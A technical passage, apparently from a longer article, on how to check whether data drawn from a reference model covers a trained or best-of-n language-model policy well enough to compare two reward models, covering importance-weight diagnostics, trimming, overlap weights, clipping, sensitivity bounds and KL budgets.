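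Errors in the log-probabilities also contributed to the failure, and Landesberg and Narayan say they can't cleanly separate the two causes, so they ran a simulation with exact weights. For moderate and large changes in policy, TTC fell from above 0.8 for 25-token sequences to below 0.01 for 400-token sequences. The error from importance weighting grew from about 0.02 to about 0.5, while the error from fresh samples stayed near 0.01. Long responses are therefore enough to cause the failure. But the outcome in this simulation depended only on the first token, so weighting by that token's ratio alone would have avoided the failure. Outside a simulation, an analyst seldom knows that weighting by so little of the response is enough.

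### What carries over to reward models

*Causal Judge Evaluation* estimates the value of policies and doesn't compare two reward models, so the 47% and 94% are not predictions of how often a reward distance misleads. But the weights depend only on $\mathcal{D}$ and the policy, not on the quantity being averaged, so the low raw ESS, the artificial rise after stabilisation and the errors in log-probabilities would also appear in a reward comparison on the same data.

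The bound needs a change. Its noise term $\sigma_T$ comes from outcomes that vary even for a fixed response, such as human ratings. Two fixed reward models always return the same scores for the same response, so $\sigma_T$ is zero and the bound is zero too. A similar floor returns if the two models differ by at least $\delta$ throughout $T$. Without self-normalisation, the standard error is then at least

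$$\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\sqrt{\delta^2\,\frac{\alpha^2}{\beta}\,(1+\chi^2_T) - g^2}$$

where $g$ is the true gap in mean score. Poor coverage therefore does little harm where the models agree and a lot where they disagree.

### Testing with a known answer

*Diagnosing and Responding to Violations in the Positivity Assumption* (Petersen, Porter and colleagues, 2010) proposes using a simulation, the parametric bootstrap, to check whether poor overlap is biasing an estimate. The analyst fits models of treatment and outcome to the data and generates many artificial datasets from them. The true effect in these datasets is known because the fitted models imply it. If the estimates from these datasets are wrong on average, poor overlap is probably biasing the real estimate as well.

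An ordinary bootstrap isn't a substitute for the parametric version because it only resamples the data in hand. If the original sample misses $x$, every resample misses it too. The parametric version has a milder form of this weakness, since a model fitted to data without $x$ may never generate it.

For language models, the analyst can often sample $\mathcal{D}$ directly and skip the fitted models. They can then copy a reward model and change the copy in a known way, for example by adding 1 to the score of every answer that contains code. They use samples from the policy, or from a stand-in, to estimate how much this should change the mean score, then check whether weighted samples from $\mathcal{D}$ recover that change.

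In the rare-action example with the difference planted at $x$, the correct answer is 0.5, but self-normalised estimates from 1,000 draws each average about 0.09. Without self-normalisation, the estimates average 0.5, but nine in ten are exactly zero, so the spread needs checking as well as the average. This test covers only differences that someone thinks to plant.

### Coverage of the features behind the scores

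Reinforcement-learning theory offers a less demanding measure. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* recommends estimating coverage with density ratios or ridge leverage scores, and holding back deployment if coverage is poor. A leverage score measures how well a dataset covers the direction of a new example's feature vector.

It suits reward models that compute their scores as linear functions of internal features. Let $\phi$ list the features of both models, so that $\Delta = \theta\cdot\phi$ for some fixed vector $\theta$. Let $\Sigma_{\mathcal{D}}$ be the average of $\phi\phi^\top$ under $\mathcal{D}$, and $\bar\phi_\pi$ the average of $\phi$ under the policy. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

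$$\big|\mathbb{E}_{d_\pi}[\Delta]\big| \;\le\; \sqrt{\bar\phi_\pi^\top\,\Sigma_{\mathcal{D}}^{-1}\,\bar\phi_\pi}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}[\Delta^2]}$$

The first square root replaces $C$ and can be far smaller. In the word-choice example, suppose the difference between the reward models is a constant plus a separate contribution from each of the 500 choices. The factor is then about 4.6, while $C$ is about 18,000. The factor is small because the policy shifts each choice only slightly and $\mathcal{D}$ contains plenty of variation in every choice.

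If $\mathcal{D}$ has no variation in some direction, $\Sigma_{\mathcal{D}}$ has no inverse. The "ridge" is a small constant added to the diagonal of $\Sigma_{\mathcal{D}}$ to make it invertible, and the bound then needs an extra term for the size of $\theta$. This is a practical concern for large models. If two reward models have 4,096 features each, they have 8,192 in total, and the analyst needs well over that many samples from $\mathcal{D}$.

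### Warning values and next steps

In the table below, the cut-offs for TTC, ESS and the tail index are Landesberg and Narayan's defaults. The tail index measures how quickly the largest weights fall off, and a value below 2 suggests infinite variance. The 10% limits and the range for the mean weight are rough starting points. "Tolerance" means the largest gap in mean score that the claim allows.

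| Diagnostic | Warning value | Blind spot | Next action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average log-ratio on policy samples | Above $\log n$, for $n$ draws from $\mathcal{D}$ | Rare responses with very large ratios; errors in log-probabilities | Compare the policy with itself to test the log-probabilities, then sample closer to the policy |
| Largest weight | Over 10% of the total, or a tail index below 2 | Anything missing from the sample | Read that response and draw more like it |
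| Mean weight, before normalising | Below 0.9 or above 1.1 | Gaps where the policy spends little time; lucky draws | Draw more, and treat a lasting shortfall as structural |
| ESS, from raw weights | Below 30% of $n$ | Anything missing from the sample | Reject the weighted estimate |
| Classifier accuracy $a$ | $(2a-1)R$ above the tolerance | Differences that a weak classifier misses | Read the samples it most confidently assigns to the policy |
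| Policy samples with no close neighbour | Over 10%, where 5% is normal | Changes that the embedding ignores | Score those samples with both reward models |
| TTC | Below 0.70 | Policies that concentrate on a few typical responses | Score fresh samples from the policy |
| Planted difference | Average error or spread above the tolerance | Differences that nobody planted | Add samples that contain the planted feature |
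| Leverage factor | Factor times root-mean-square difference above the tolerance | Scores that are not linear in the features | Add samples that vary in the poorly covered direction |

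## What to do when overlap fails

Most of the next actions in that table are ways to collect better samples. When that isn't possible, the analyst can narrow the claim, reweight the data, settle for a bound or restrict the policy, and each remedy supports a different claim.

### Trimming

Trimming drops the regions with poor overlap and restricts the conclusion to what remains. Suppose a drug study has 500 men and 500 women. Half of the men took the drug, but only 5 of the women did, so any estimate of the drug's effect on women depends on those 5. If individual outcomes have variance $\sigma^2$, the estimated average effect for all 1,000 patients has a variance of about $0.053\sigma^2$. Dropping the women leaves an estimate for men alone with a variance of $0.008\sigma^2$, less than a sixth as large.

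Crump, Hotz and colleagues generalise a two-group example like this one in *Moving the Goalposts* (2006). If outcomes are equally noisy for everyone, the subgroup with the most precise estimate is the people whose propensity scores lie between some $\alpha$ and $1-\alpha$. The best $\alpha$ depends on how the scores are distributed. The published version, *Dealing with limited overlap in estimation of average treatment effects* (2009), recommends keeping people with scores from 0.1 to 0.9 as a good approximation for a wide range of distributions.

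Crump and colleagues applied the method to a well-known job-training dataset, which pairs men from a training programme with a comparison group from a national survey. The two groups have little in common. *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* (Imbens and Xu, 2024) reports that the trainees had earned about $1,500 on average in 1975 and the comparison men about $19,000. The optimal rule dropped 2,363 of the 2,675 men, and Crump and colleagues calculated that this cut the variance by a factor of 160,000.

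Restricting the sample to the remaining 312 men changes the estimand to the treatment effect among people who might plausibly have been in either group. Crump and colleagues admit that they have no intrinsic interest in this subgroup, but argue that a precise estimate for some people can be more useful than a very imprecise one for everyone, for example when the question is whether a drug harms anyone at all. The estimand stays the same only under an extra assumption, such as that the treatment effect is equal for everyone.

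Trimming also fixes only overlap. Imbens and Xu found that modern methods give similar estimates on the job-training data once the groups overlap. But placebo tests, which look for an "effect" of the training on earnings from before it began, generally did not support a causal reading of those estimates.

### The bound after trimming

For reward models, trimming means dropping every state-action pair whose density ratio $w$ exceeds a cutoff $t$. No lower cutoff is needed, because pairs that the policy rarely visits contribute little to the gap in its mean score. Crump and colleagues' upper propensity-score cutoff of 0.9 corresponds to $t = 9$, but they derived their rule for noisy outcomes. That value has no special status here because two fixed reward models have no noise.

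Let $q$ be the share of the policy's own behaviour that falls in the dropped region, and let $B$ be the largest possible difference between the two models' scores. Split the gap into a kept part and a dropped part. On the kept part, the policy visits each pair at most $t$ times as often as $\mathcal{D}$ does. On the dropped part, the models can differ by at most $B$. Therefore

$$\big|\mathbb{E}_{d_\pi}[\Delta]\big| \;\le\; t\;\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[|\Delta|\,\mathbf{1}\{w \le t\}\big] \;+\; q\,B$$

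where $\mathbf{1}\{w \le t\}$ is 1 for kept pairs and 0 for dropped ones. The bound holds even if $\mathcal{D}$ gives some pairs no weight, since those pairs count as dropped.

In the rare-action example, only $x$, with a ratio of 5,000, exceeds a cutoff of 20. The two models agree perfectly on everything else, so the first term is zero. But $x$ makes up half of what the policy does, so $q = 0.5$. If both models score from 0 to 1, then $B = 1$ and the bound is 0.5, all of it from the half of the policy's behaviour that the trimmed comparison doesn't test.

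An analyst who reports only how much *data* the trimming removed would give a very different impression, because $x$ is 0.01% of $\mathcal{D}$. The figure to report is $q$. It is easy to estimate even without samples from the policy, since

$$q = 1 - \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[w\,\mathbf{1}\{w \le t\}\big]$$

In the rare-action example, even a thousand draws from $\mathcal{D}$ that miss $x$ give the correct $q$ of 0.5, provided the ratios are exact and not self-normalised.

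The analyst can then choose the cutoff based on the claim. If the tolerance is 0.1 and $B$ is 1, the analyst might allot half the tolerance to the dropped part, which limits $q$ to at most 0.05, and look for a cutoff that also keeps the first term below 0.05. If no cutoff meets both conditions, trimming can't support the claim. Many reward models have no fixed range, so $B$ is infinite and the bound is uninformative unless the analyst caps the scores and makes the claim about the capped scores.

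Trimming works poorly for long responses. D'Amour and colleagues prove that a rule that keeps only samples with propensity scores between $\eta$ and $1-\eta$ retains at most a share equal to the best classifier's error rate divided by $\eta$. With a 99% accurate classifier and $\eta = 0.1$, that is at most 10% of the pooled sample. In the example with 500 word choices, a cutoff of 20 keeps less than 6% of the policy's responses.

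A trimmed comparison is more useful for finding disagreement than for ruling it out. If the kept part contributes 0.3 to the gap between the two models' mean scores for the policy, and the dropped part could offset at most 0.1, the means differ by at least 0.2.

### When an optimiser seeks out the dropped region

Training moves a policy towards high scores, and so often further into the region that the analyst dropped, whereas leaving patients over 80 out of a study doesn't make them more numerous.

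The connection is exact in the simplest case. Suppose $\mathcal{D}$ is the reference model, and training maximises a reward $r$ minus a KL penalty of strength $\beta$. By the formula given earlier for the best policy, the density ratio for a prompt $x$ and response $y$ is

$$w(x,y) = \frac{e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. For any given prompt, a cutoff on $w$ is therefore a cutoff on the score. Trimming removes the responses that the training reward likes best, which are also the ones where an error in it does the most damage.

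The dropped share can grow quickly too. Suppose a response has a probability of 0.0001 under the reference model, and the reward model overrates it by 5 points relative to all other responses. With $\beta = 1$, the trained policy gives it a probability of about 1.5%. Halving $\beta$ raises that to 69%. A $q$ that is small at one checkpoint may therefore not be small at a later one.

### Overlap weights

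Trimming uses an all-or-nothing cutoff, and the answer can depend heavily on where it is set. In *Balancing Covariates via Propensity Score Weighting*, Li, Morgan and Zaslavsky (2016) mention an example in which keeping only scores from 0.1 to 0.9 removed 90% of the sample. They propose a gradual alternative called overlap weights, where each patient's weight is the probability of having been in the other group. If $e(x)$ is the propensity score of a patient with characteristics $x$, the weight is $1-e(x)$ for treated patients and $e(x)$ for untreated patients.

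Overlap weights cannot exceed 1, so no single patient can dominate the estimate. If outcomes are equally noisy, these weights also give the smallest large-sample variance of any weighting that makes the two groups comparable. The estimate describes the original population reweighted by $e(x)(1-e(x))$, where $e(x)$ is the propensity score, so patients with a score of one half count most. Li and colleagues argue that this population is worth studying in its own right because it consists of patients for whom doctors currently choose each treatment fairly often.

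For reward models, pool equal numbers of draws from the policy and from $\mathcal{D}$. The overlap population then has weights proportional to

$$\frac{d_\pi(s,a)\,\mathcal{D}(s,a)}{d_\pi(s,a)+\mathcal{D}(s,a)}$$

The overlap population gives large weight only to responses that are common under both distributions. In the rare-action example, $x$ makes up 0.03% of this population, so the mean difference between the models is 0.0003, compared with 0.5 for the deployed policy. Half of the responses users receive from the new assistant will be $x$, so the smaller figure doesn't describe how much the models disagree on those responses. It could still be interesting to know whether the two reward models agree on the overlap population, which an old and a new assistant might share.

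Zhu, Mitra and Roy (2021) argue in *Addressing Positivity Violations in Causal Effect Estimation using Gaussian Process Priors* that trimming and overlap weights may suit structural violations but not practical ones. If doctors would never give a drug to some group (a structural violation), a study can ignore that group without losing much. If a group is missing by chance (a practical violation), people still want an answer that includes it. By the same reasoning, it is safe to ignore part of a policy's behaviour only if something prevents that behaviour after deployment.

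### Reweighting and clipped weights

Importance weighting keeps the original claim but can be wildly variable. A common compromise is to clip the weights, replacing $w$ by $t$ wherever it exceeds $t$. Clipping lowers the variance and introduces a bias of at most

$$B\,\big(1-\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}[\min(w,t)]\big)$$

The table shows the effect in the rare-action example with 1,000 draws from $\mathcal{D}$ and no self-normalisation. The true gap is 0.5.

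| Largest weight allowed | Average estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| 500 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| 20 | 0.002 | 0.006 |

The most precise estimate is almost entirely wrong, but its bias bound is 0.498, so an analyst who reports both won't mislead readers.

### Off-policy corrected reward modelling

Reweighting can also change how developers train a reward model. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use it to adapt a reward model to a policy that has moved away from the labelled data. Their method goes as follows:

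1. Sample pairs of responses from the initial policy, label them, and train a reward model.
2. Train the policy on that reward model for a fixed number of updates.
3. Retrain the reward model on the same labels, but weight each comparison by how much likelier the current policy is to produce it.
4. Continue training the policy on the new reward model, with the KL penalty now measured from the current policy. Repeat steps 3 and 4 as needed.

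The weight of a comparison is the product of its two responses' density ratios, so a comparison between $x$ and an ordinary response has a weight of $5{,}000 \times 0.5 = 2{,}500$, while a comparison between two ordinary responses has a weight of 0.25. The weighting makes no difference to a reward model that can fit people's preferences everywhere and has unlimited data. Real models have limited capacity and data, so the weights make them fit best on the responses the policy now tends to produce.

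Ackermann and colleagues bound how far the retrained model's loss on the current policy's comparisons can exceed the best achievable loss. If no weight exceeds $W$ and no comparison's loss exceeds $C_l$, then with $N$ comparisons and probability at least $1-\delta$, the excess is at most

$$W\left(4\,\mathfrak{R}_N + C_l\sqrt{\frac{2}{N}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}}\right)$$

where $\mathfrak{R}_N$ measures the flexibility of the reward model and shrinks as $N$ grows. The bound is proportional to the largest weight. Since both terms typically shrink like $1/\sqrt N$, a $W$ of 10 needs about 100 times as many comparisons as a $W$ of 1 for the same guarantee.

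The method was tested on summaries of Reddit posts and on chatbot instructions. A larger reward model replaced human labellers and also evaluated the results. The table gives the share of prompts on which the trained policy beat a reference response.

| Task and model | Standard training | Corrected, three stages |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 89.6% |
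| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Chatbot, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Chatbot, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 69.5% |

Only the first row is an average over several runs. The largest gain is over a baseline that looks oddly weak, since standard training did worse on the 2.8-billion-parameter model than on either the smaller or the larger Pythia model.

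It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from reweighting. In a separate single-run comparison, standard training won 59.6% of the time. Keeping the original reward model and changing only the reference point of the KL penalty raised that to 67.5%. The full method reached 68.6% after two stages and 71.7% after three. Reweighting may therefore have added between 1 and 4 points, which is comparable to the variation of 2 or 3 points between runs in the main experiments.

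The weights in the language-model experiments were also almost equal. To reduce variance, Ackermann and colleagues capped each weight at 10 with a smooth formula and then raised it to the power 0.001, so no weight could exceed 1.0023. In their dataset of 278,496 comparisons, $x$ would appear in about 56. The raw weights would give those 56 two-thirds of the total weight, but after flattening, each would count only 0.4% more than an ordinary comparison. Larger exponents, up to 0.03, did no better. The clearest demonstration of raw weights is a toy problem with two-dimensional actions and a tiny neural network as the reward model. Three rounds of reweighting brought the policy close to the optimum in that problem, while standard training stalled.

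Reweighting of this kind only partly repairs training overlap. It makes better use of labels on responses that the policy now favours, but it can't supply a comparison containing $x$ if the labelled data has none. It doesn't affect evaluation overlap. It produces a new reward model, so any distance computed on the old one has to be recomputed.

### Bounding what the data cannot estimate

The trimmed bound assumes the worst case, that the models differ by $B$ throughout the dropped region. An analyst who assumes that scores change gradually can get a tighter bound. Ma, Huang and Namkoong (2025), in *A Sensitivity Approach to Causal Inference Under Limited Overlap*, split a treatment effect into the part from the region with good overlap and the part that trimming would discard. They use ordinary confidence intervals for the first part. For the second, they find the worst case over all outcome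 functions whose slope is at most $L$, so outcomes for two people a distance $d$ apart differ by at most $Ld$. Adding the endpoints of the two intervals, each at a stricter confidence level, gives an interval for the whole population.

Nobody knows the right $L$, so Ma and colleagues vary it and look for the value where the conclusion fails. To judge whether that value is plausible, they measure slopes in the region with good overlap. In a simulated example, the 80th percentile of those slopes was about 5 and the 95th about 14. Intervals based on 5 could be too narrow, while those based on 14 reliably contained the truth.

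They also took 539 people from a randomised trial of bonuses for unemployed workers who found jobs, and subsampled them to imitate an observational study with poor overlap. The people with the most extreme predicted effects had the most extreme chances of treatment. As they enlarged the region of poor overlap, confidence intervals from the trimmed data contained the true effect less often. This is a reasonable imitation of the problem with optimised policies, because the data were thinnest where the effect was most unusual.

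For reward models, suppose the dropped region holds a share $q$ of the policy's behaviour. Match each dropped response to its nearest kept neighbour. Let $\delta$ be the average absolute difference $|\Delta|$ at those neighbours, $\rho$ the average distance to them, and $L$ the steepest slope of $\Delta$. The dropped region then contributes at most

$$q\,(\delta + L\rho)$$

instead of $qB$. With $q = 0.3$, $\delta = 0.02$, $\rho = 0.5$ and $L = 0.4$, the contribution is at most 0.066, compared with 0.3 for $B = 1$. If the tolerance is 0.1 and the kept part uses up 0.02 of it, the claim survives as long as $L$ is below about 0.49.

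Anyone who has the dropped responses can score them with both models, so this bound is mainly useful in two other situations. The first is when the policy doesn't exist yet, and the analyst can only guess how far it will move from $\mathcal{D}$. The second is training overlap, where $\Delta$ is the difference between a reward model and people's real preferences, and the dropped responses have no labels.

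Zhu and colleagues make the uncertainty grow with distance instead of fixing a maximum slope. They model the treatment effect as a Gaussian process, in which nearby patients have similar effects. In a simple case with one treated and one untreated patient, the variance of the estimated effect for the untreated one is

$$\eta^2\left[1 - \frac{\eta^2}{\sigma^2+\eta^2}\,e^{-(d/l)^2}\right]$$

Here $\eta^2$ is the variance of the effect before seeing any data, $\sigma^2$ is the noise in outcomes, $d$ is the distance between the patients, and $l$ is the distance over which effects stay similar. With $\eta^2 = 1$ and $\sigma^2 = 0.25$, the remaining variance is 0.2 at distance zero, 0.71 at distance $l$ and 0.99 at distance $2l$. Far from the data, the estimate returns to their model's starting assumption of zero effect. If the same method were used to estimate the difference between two reward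 models, its best guess where there is no evidence would be that they agree perfectly, so any such estimate needs to be reported with its variance.

Both methods, like the neighbour check, depend on a sensible measure of distance. Training also pushes the policy towards regions where scores rise steeply, so slopes measured where $\mathcal{D}$ is dense may underestimate the slopes where the policy ends up.

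### Constraining the policy

A developer can narrow the policy to fit the data instead of narrowing the claim. Ackermann and colleagues describe the main purpose of the KL penalty as keeping the policy in the region where the reward model is accurate. But the penalty limits only the average log-ratio, so a few ratios can still be very large, as in the rare-action example.

Best-of-$n$ sampling limits the largest ratio directly. It draws $n$ responses from the reference model and returns the one with the highest reward score. A response can be returned only if it is drawn, and the probability of drawing it at least once is at most $n$ times its probability in a single draw. So if $\mathcal{D}$ is the reference model on the same prompts, $K$ is at most $n$. With $n = 16$, the probability of $x$ can't exceed 0.16%, whatever its reward score, and the gap in mean score is at most 0.0016. This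 takes 16 times as much generation and usually brings less improvement than full training.

A developer who has already trained a policy can apply the trimming cutoff at deployment. Whenever the policy produces a response with $w > t$, the system discards it and returns a fresh draw from the reference model. For any prompt, the system then produces each response at most $t+1$ times as often as the reference model does, so a cutoff of 20 gives a $K$ of at most 21. The claim covers everything that users receive. In the rare-action example, the system would replace every $x$, and the gap would fall from 0.5 to 0.00005. This method gives up too much when responses are long. In the word-choice example, the system would replace more than 94% of the policy's responses and lose nearly all the effect of training.

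Neither method affects the prompts, so if $\mathcal{D}$ lacks a certain kind of question, the developer has to route those questions elsewhere or leave them out of the claim.

### Sampling and labelling the disputed region

If the policy can run safely, fresh samples from it are better than any of the corrections above. The analyst can still estimate the kept part of the gap from $\mathcal{D}$, use fresh samples only for the dropped part, and add the two estimates. If the differences on $m$ fresh samples from the dropped region have standard deviation $s$, the estimate of the dropped part has a standard error of $qs/\sqrt m$, which is 0.0025 for $q = 0.05$, $s = 0.5$ and $m = 100$. A small dropped region therefore needs few fresh samples, provided someone can produce them from that region.

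Repairing training overlap also requires labels on the current policy's responses. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that new labels would address their problem, but they use reweighting because labels are costly and slow to collect. When the budget is limited, the first labels should go to dropped responses that the policy produces often and on which the two reward models disagree, because at least one model must be wrong there.

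Retraining the reward model on new labels changes it, and training the policy on the new reward model changes the policy again. The analyst has to recompute $q$ after each round, using the latest policy and the enlarged dataset, and can stop once $qB$ is within the tolerance.

### An order of decisions

The remedies that keep the claim closest to the deployed policy should come first.

1. If the policy exists and can run safely, sample it and score the samples with both models. The claim then covers the policy as it is. Label some of the samples if the claim is also about what people prefer.
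2. If it can't run freely, or doesn't exist yet, see whether deployment can use best-of-$n$ sampling or a fallback to the reference model. The claim then covers the restricted system and lapses if anyone removes the restriction.
3. If neither is possible but the raw weights pass the earlier checks, reweight $\mathcal{D}$. The claim still covers the whole policy, within the estimate's error and any bias from clipping.
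4. If the weights fail, trim, and report $q$ together with the bound. Replace $B$ by a smoothness bound only with a stated $L$ and a reason to believe it.
5. If the bound is still wider than the tolerance, report the distance as a fact about $\mathcal{D}$ and make no claim about the policy.

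## Applying the procedure to language-model reward models

Suppose a company judges its chat assistant's answers with reward model A and wants to improve the assistant using reward model B, which is smaller and cheaper. It could sample $n$ answers to each prompt and show the user the one that B scores highest (best-of-$n$ selection), or it could train the assistant on B's scores by reinforcement learning. The current assistant is the reference model, and the improved policy doesn't exist yet.

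The company claims that, on this month's prompts, A and B agree to within 0.15 on how much the new policy improves on the reference model. Both policies answer the same prompts, so comparing improvements cancels any constant that A or B adds to the scores of all answers to a prompt. To put A and B on a common scale, the company divides each one's scores by their standard deviation among reference answers to the same prompt. It uses the same two divisors in every later comparison.

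### Agreement within prompts

Both methods choose among answers to a single prompt. Adding a constant to every score for that prompt doesn't change which answer wins. It doesn't change the best policy under a KL penalty either, because the normalising constant $Z(x)$ absorbs it. But a correlation computed over all prompts at once does count these constants. If $b_A$ and $b_B$ are the shares of each model's variance that lie between prompts, the overall correlation is

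$$r = \sqrt{b_A b_B}\;r_{\text{between}} + \sqrt{(1-b_A)(1-b_B)}\;r_{\text{within}}$$

where $r_{\text{between}}$ is the correlation of the prompt averages and $r_{\text{within}}$ is the correlation that remains after subtracting them.

Suppose 80% of each model's variance lies between prompts. If A and B agree perfectly on the prompt averages but rank every pair of answers to the same prompt in opposite orders, $r$ is $0.8 - 0.2 = 0.6$, which looks like moderate agreement. If they agree perfectly within prompts but their prompt averages are unrelated, $r$ is only 0.2, even though they would always choose the same answer to a prompt.

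Landesberg (2026) measured this effect in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*. GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts. The answers came from the Llama policies used in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, except the unhelpful one. GPT-5's scores correlated with the reference labels at 0.47 overall, but only 0.27 within prompts. Picking the highest-scoring answer to each prompt captured 21.0% of the improvement that perfect selection would have brought over a random pick. That answer was the best one 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% by chance.

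Prompt averages accounted for 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% in the labels. With these shares in the formula, the ranking within prompts contributes only about 0.06 of the overall correlation of 0.47. A judge that ranked the answers to each prompt at random would still have an overall correlation of about 0.41.

Landesberg repeated the comparison with five judges on 500 prompts.

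| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Share of possible gain captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

Landesberg estimates from the main benchmark that best-of-4 needs a within-prompt correlation of about 0.42 to capture half of the possible gain, and 0.76 to capture three quarters. These thresholds depend on the candidates. Adding the deliberately unhelpful answers to the main benchmark raised the overall correlation from 0.47 to 0.82 and the captured gain to 67.2%, although the judge was no better at telling good answers apart.

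Some of the loss came from ties. The judge used only about 20 distinct scores, so it gave both answers the same score in 67% of pairs. When Landesberg had it compare the answers directly on 7,000 pairs, ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9% and the captured gain rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. In a stricter best-of-4 test, however, direct comparison did worse than scoring. Reward models that output a real number rarely produce ties.

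The study compares judges with labels rather than two reward models with each other, and it involves no training, so its percentages don't measure how well A and B agree. But the formula applies to any two sets of scores, so the company should report the within-prompt figure by scoring several reference answers to each prompt and subtracting each model's average for that prompt from its scores. If it averages over the same $k$ answers that it compares, the root-mean-square difference shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt{1-1/k}$, which makes it 13% too small for 4 answers and 3% too small for 16. This doesn't affect the correlation.

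Within-prompt agreement is the wrong measure when a team pools answers to many prompts and keeps the highest-scoring ones, as it might when filtering training data. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) used six reward models to select the top 30% of 1,512 answers to 378 prompts, then repeated the selection after subtracting each prompt's average score on a separate set of reference answers. The subtraction left every within-prompt ranking unchanged but replaced 23% to 50% of the selected answers. The average helpfulness of the selection fell by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a 0-to-4 scale. The worst-affected model lost about three quarters of its advantage over random selection. If the company also plans to filter data with B, it needs a separate comparison that keeps the prompt averages.

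### Best-of-n selection

A best-of-$n$ policy can return only what the reference model produces, so its density ratio has a firm limit. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive its exact probabilities. For a given prompt and response $y$, let $F$ be the chance that a single reference response scores no higher than $y$, and $F^-$ the chance that it scores strictly lower. If no two responses have the same score, $F - F^-$ is the reference probability of $y$. The winner scores no higher than $y$ when all $n$ candidates do, which has probability $F^n$. It scores strictly lower than $y$ with probability $(F^-)^n$. The policy therefore returns $y$ with probability $F^n - (F^-)^n$. Dividing by the reference probability gives

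$$w(y) = \frac{F^n-(F^-)^n}{F-F^-} = F^{n-1} + F^{n-2}F^- + \dots + (F^-)^{n-1} \;\le\; n$$

The sum has $n$ terms and none exceeds 1, so the ratio is at most $n$. It comes close to $n$ only for rare responses near the top of the ranking. With $n = 16$ and no single response very likely, a response at the 90th percentile becomes 3.3 times as common, while one at the median almost disappears. The limit also holds when scores can tie, and for any other way of choosing among $n$ draws, because, as argued earlier, a response can't be chosen without being drawn.

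The average-case coefficient is much smaller. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, bounds the chi-squared divergence of best-of-$n$ from the reference model by $(n-1)^2/(2n-1)$, under conditions that allow tied scores. Since $C^2$ is 1 plus that divergence,

$$C \;\le\; \frac{n}{\sqrt{2n-1}}$$

For best-of-16 this is 2.9, and the factor for centred scores, $\sqrt{C^2-1}$, is at most 2.7.

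An agreement figure computed on reference samples therefore limits how much A and B can differ on the improvement from best-of-$n$. Suppose their within-prompt correlation on reference answers is 0.95. On the common scale, their root-mean-square difference is $\sqrt{2(1-0.95)} \approx 0.32$, so even in the worst case they differ on the improvement from best-of-16 by at most $2.7 \times 0.32 \approx 0.85$. If the scores are roughly bell-shaped, picking the best of 16 by B raises B's mean score by about 1.77 and A's by about $0.95 \times 1.77 \approx 1.68$, a gap of 0.09.

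The company can avoid assuming normal distributions by sampling 16 answers to each prompt from the reference model, selecting the one B scores highest, and scoring the selected answers with both reward models. This requires no further training, because best-of-$n$ sampling uses only the reference model and B. The bound is mainly useful when a published agreement figure comes without samples, or when $n$ is too large to simulate.

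The same samples also show what the company would lose, by A's standards, if B made the choice. Let $y_A$ and $y_B$ be the two models' picks from the same candidates, and let $\Delta$ be A's score minus B's. B scores its own pick at least as high as $y_A$, so

$$A(y_A) - A(y_B) \;\le\; \Delta(y_A) - \Delta(y_B)$$

Any constant that either model adds for the prompt cancels on the right-hand side. The loss is small whenever the models differ by similar amounts on the two picks.

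The guarantee weakens as $n$ grows. Huang and colleagues bound the regret of best-of-$n$ by two terms. One shrinks like $1/n$, because more draws make it more likely that a good response is among the candidates. The other grows like $\sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the reward model's root-mean-square error under the reference model. They construct cases in which the regret grows at that rate, up to logarithmic factors. In one of their experiments on school mathematics problems, accuracy first rose with $n$ and then fell, while the reward model's scores kept rising. They propose an alternative that accepts or rejects candidates at random, with probabilities that depend on their scores. Its largest density ratio depends on a setting that the developer chooses rather than on $n$, so the developer can use more samples without weakening the coverage guarantee.

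### Reinforcement learning and the KL budget

Reinforcement learning has no such limit on individual responses, and as noted earlier, a KL penalty doesn't supply one. In the rare-action example, training raises a response $x$ from one in 10,000 to half of all outputs. The KL divergence is

$$0.5\,\ln\frac{0.5}{0.0001} + 0.5\,\ln\frac{0.5}{0.9999} \;\approx\; 4.26 - 0.35 \;\approx\; 3.9 \text{ nats}$$

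The table compares this policy with best-of-$n$ selection. The figures for best-of-$n$ are upper limits, and its KL limit is $\ln n - (n-1)/n$.

| Policy | KL (nats) | $K$ | $C$ | Share of outputs that are $x$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-4 | 0.6 | 4 | 1.5 | 0.04% |
| Best-of-16 | 1.8 | 16 | 2.9 | 0.16% |
| Best-of-133 | 3.9 | 133 | 8.2 | 1.3% |
| Best-of-12,500 | 8.4 | 12,500 | 79 | 71% |
| Trained policy | 3.9 | 5,000 | 50 | 50% |

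Best-of-133 and the trained policy have the same KL figure, but the trained policy can produce $x$ nearly 40 times as often. A KL budget alone therefore doesn't tell the company how well reference samples cover the new policy. (Many papers treat the best-of-$n$ formula as exact. Beirami and colleagues show that it is only an upper limit. If there are just two possible responses, each with probability one half, the true divergence never exceeds 0.69 nats, however large $n$ is.)

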